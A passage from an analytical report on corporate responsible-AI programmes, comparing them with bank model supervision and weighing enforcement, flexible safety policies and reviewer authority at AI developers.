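If uncertain law is part of the reason the programmes remain immature, firm outside enforcement might be the solution. Banks are a good test case because they also rely on complicated models, for example to predict which borrowers will default, and government supervisors examine how banks manage those models.

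US supervisors issued a bulletin on checking banks' models in 2000 and much broader guidance in 2011. The 2011 guidance called for banks to list their models and have people independent of the developers examine each model's logic, monitor its use and compare its predictions with what happened. Supervisors also wanted "effective challenge", meaning that critics needed expertise, suitable incentives and enough influence to get a model changed. The ethics staff in the interviews lacked almost exactly these things.

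The guidance wasn't itself a law, but examiners could inspect a bank's records, question its staff and order improvements, and the bank couldn't refuse to let them in.

The guidance took years to produce results. In January 2012, nine months after it was issued, JPMorgan's own reviewers approved a new model for estimating how much one trading portfolio might lose. Employees ran the model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The faulty model made the danger harder to see, but it wasn't the only cause of the loss.

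The European Central Bank later spent five years, ending in 2021, reviewing banks' internal models that supervisors had already approved. It made 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, by about €275 billion. This is strong evidence that outside examiners find problems that companies and earlier reviews miss, but also that supervision can run for many years before it works well.

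The comparison with AI has an important flaw, because an AI developer can't check its estimate of catastrophic risk the way a bank can compare predicted defaults with the next year's count. A credit model also has a fairly narrow purpose, while a general-purpose model can be used to write a poem or attack a server. Bank-style examination would therefore best suit the procedural parts of a programme, such as whether every product was reviewed and whether staff followed up alerts.

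In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes arrangements for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The pilot is somewhat like the supervision of the largest US banks, which also have examiners on site, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't end the arrangement. One potential advantage of OpenAI's version is that findings could be published, while bank examination findings are normally secret.

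Responsible-AI programmes can mature without enforcement. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after July without a regulator ordering it to. In BCG's survey, 87% of respondents said people or bodies inside their organisation were mainly responsible for holding it accountable, and only 7.5% named outside regulators. But the survey dates from 2025, when few AI rules were in force, and BCG judged only a quarter of the companies fully mature.

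The evidence suggests that enforcement gets companies to do things they otherwise have little reason to do, such as publishing training-data summaries, but doesn't guarantee that they do them well. Most of these summaries appeared only around the EU's enforcement deadline, and many are vague.

### The case for lighter rules

Some of what critics call immaturity may be a deliberate choice. Google adopted its principles eight years ago, and large developers now have specialist staff, written standards and regular reviews, so "nascent" no longer fairly describes these programmes as a whole. Defenders can also argue that fixed rules go out of date and that more process costs money without making anyone safer.

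Anthropic's first policy required a thorough assessment at least every three months. The company found that this forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of broader tests and better methods, which apparently weakened the evidence, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic now also avoids listing the exact controls for future models and asks for a strong argument that a model is safe.

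BCG similarly recommends quick reviews for low-risk products so that experts have more time for dangerous ones. If a company has 100 reviewer-hours for 50 products, spending one hour on each of 45 simple products and 11 hours on each of five risky ones is almost certainly better than spending two hours on every product, provided the company sorts them correctly.

The defenders are right about heavy process, but they understate the risks of flexibility. Flexible rules let a company choose either the best safeguards for a new model or whichever ones let the launch go ahead, and outsiders often can't tell which it did. Google says it may decide on specific safeguards only once a model reaches a dangerous level, as OpenAI effectively did with Astra.

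Companies' flexibility would be easier to trust if they explained afterwards what they chose and how well it worked. They could do this without slowing a launch. A developer could publish how often it missed its own deadlines for investigating alerts while keeping its detailed tests secret.

### Which explanations fit the differences between companies

The large developers build similar technology, face the same gaps in the science and mostly operate under the same laws. These shared conditions help explain why none of them has an excellent programme, but not why Anthropic has consistently scored better than Meta.

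The differences between these programmes are best explained by how much authority reviewers have within each company. Microsoft's assessors help check that a product team has dealt with its risks, while Meta planned to let most teams confirm this themselves. OpenAI's board committee has asked for delays and got them. These arrangements vary a lot between direct competitors and affect what happens when safety staff and product teams disagree.

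The explanation doesn't fit every case. OpenAI has the clearest outside check on a launch but also had the most serious known containment failure. This may be because people need authority at the point where a problem occurs. The committee could stop a release, but the on-call staff advised that a dangerous test could continue. A senior title doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since Meta's chief ethicist approved the company's chatbot rules.

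Release pressure is the second reason. It helps explain why IBM, which isn't competing to build the most powerful model, can be so much more open than OpenAI. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all compete hard and still run quite different programmes. Competition probably harms these programmes most where safety staff are already weak, because they are less able to withstand a deadline.

Legal uncertainty ranks third, since it affects the timing of companies' work more than its quality. Changing technology and poor measurement rank last on this test, although they may be the hardest problems to solve. Better measurement would help more than its low rank suggests. The specialist who wants three more weeks for Spanish tests would have a much better chance of getting them if she could show the product manager that one answer in 40 was wrong.
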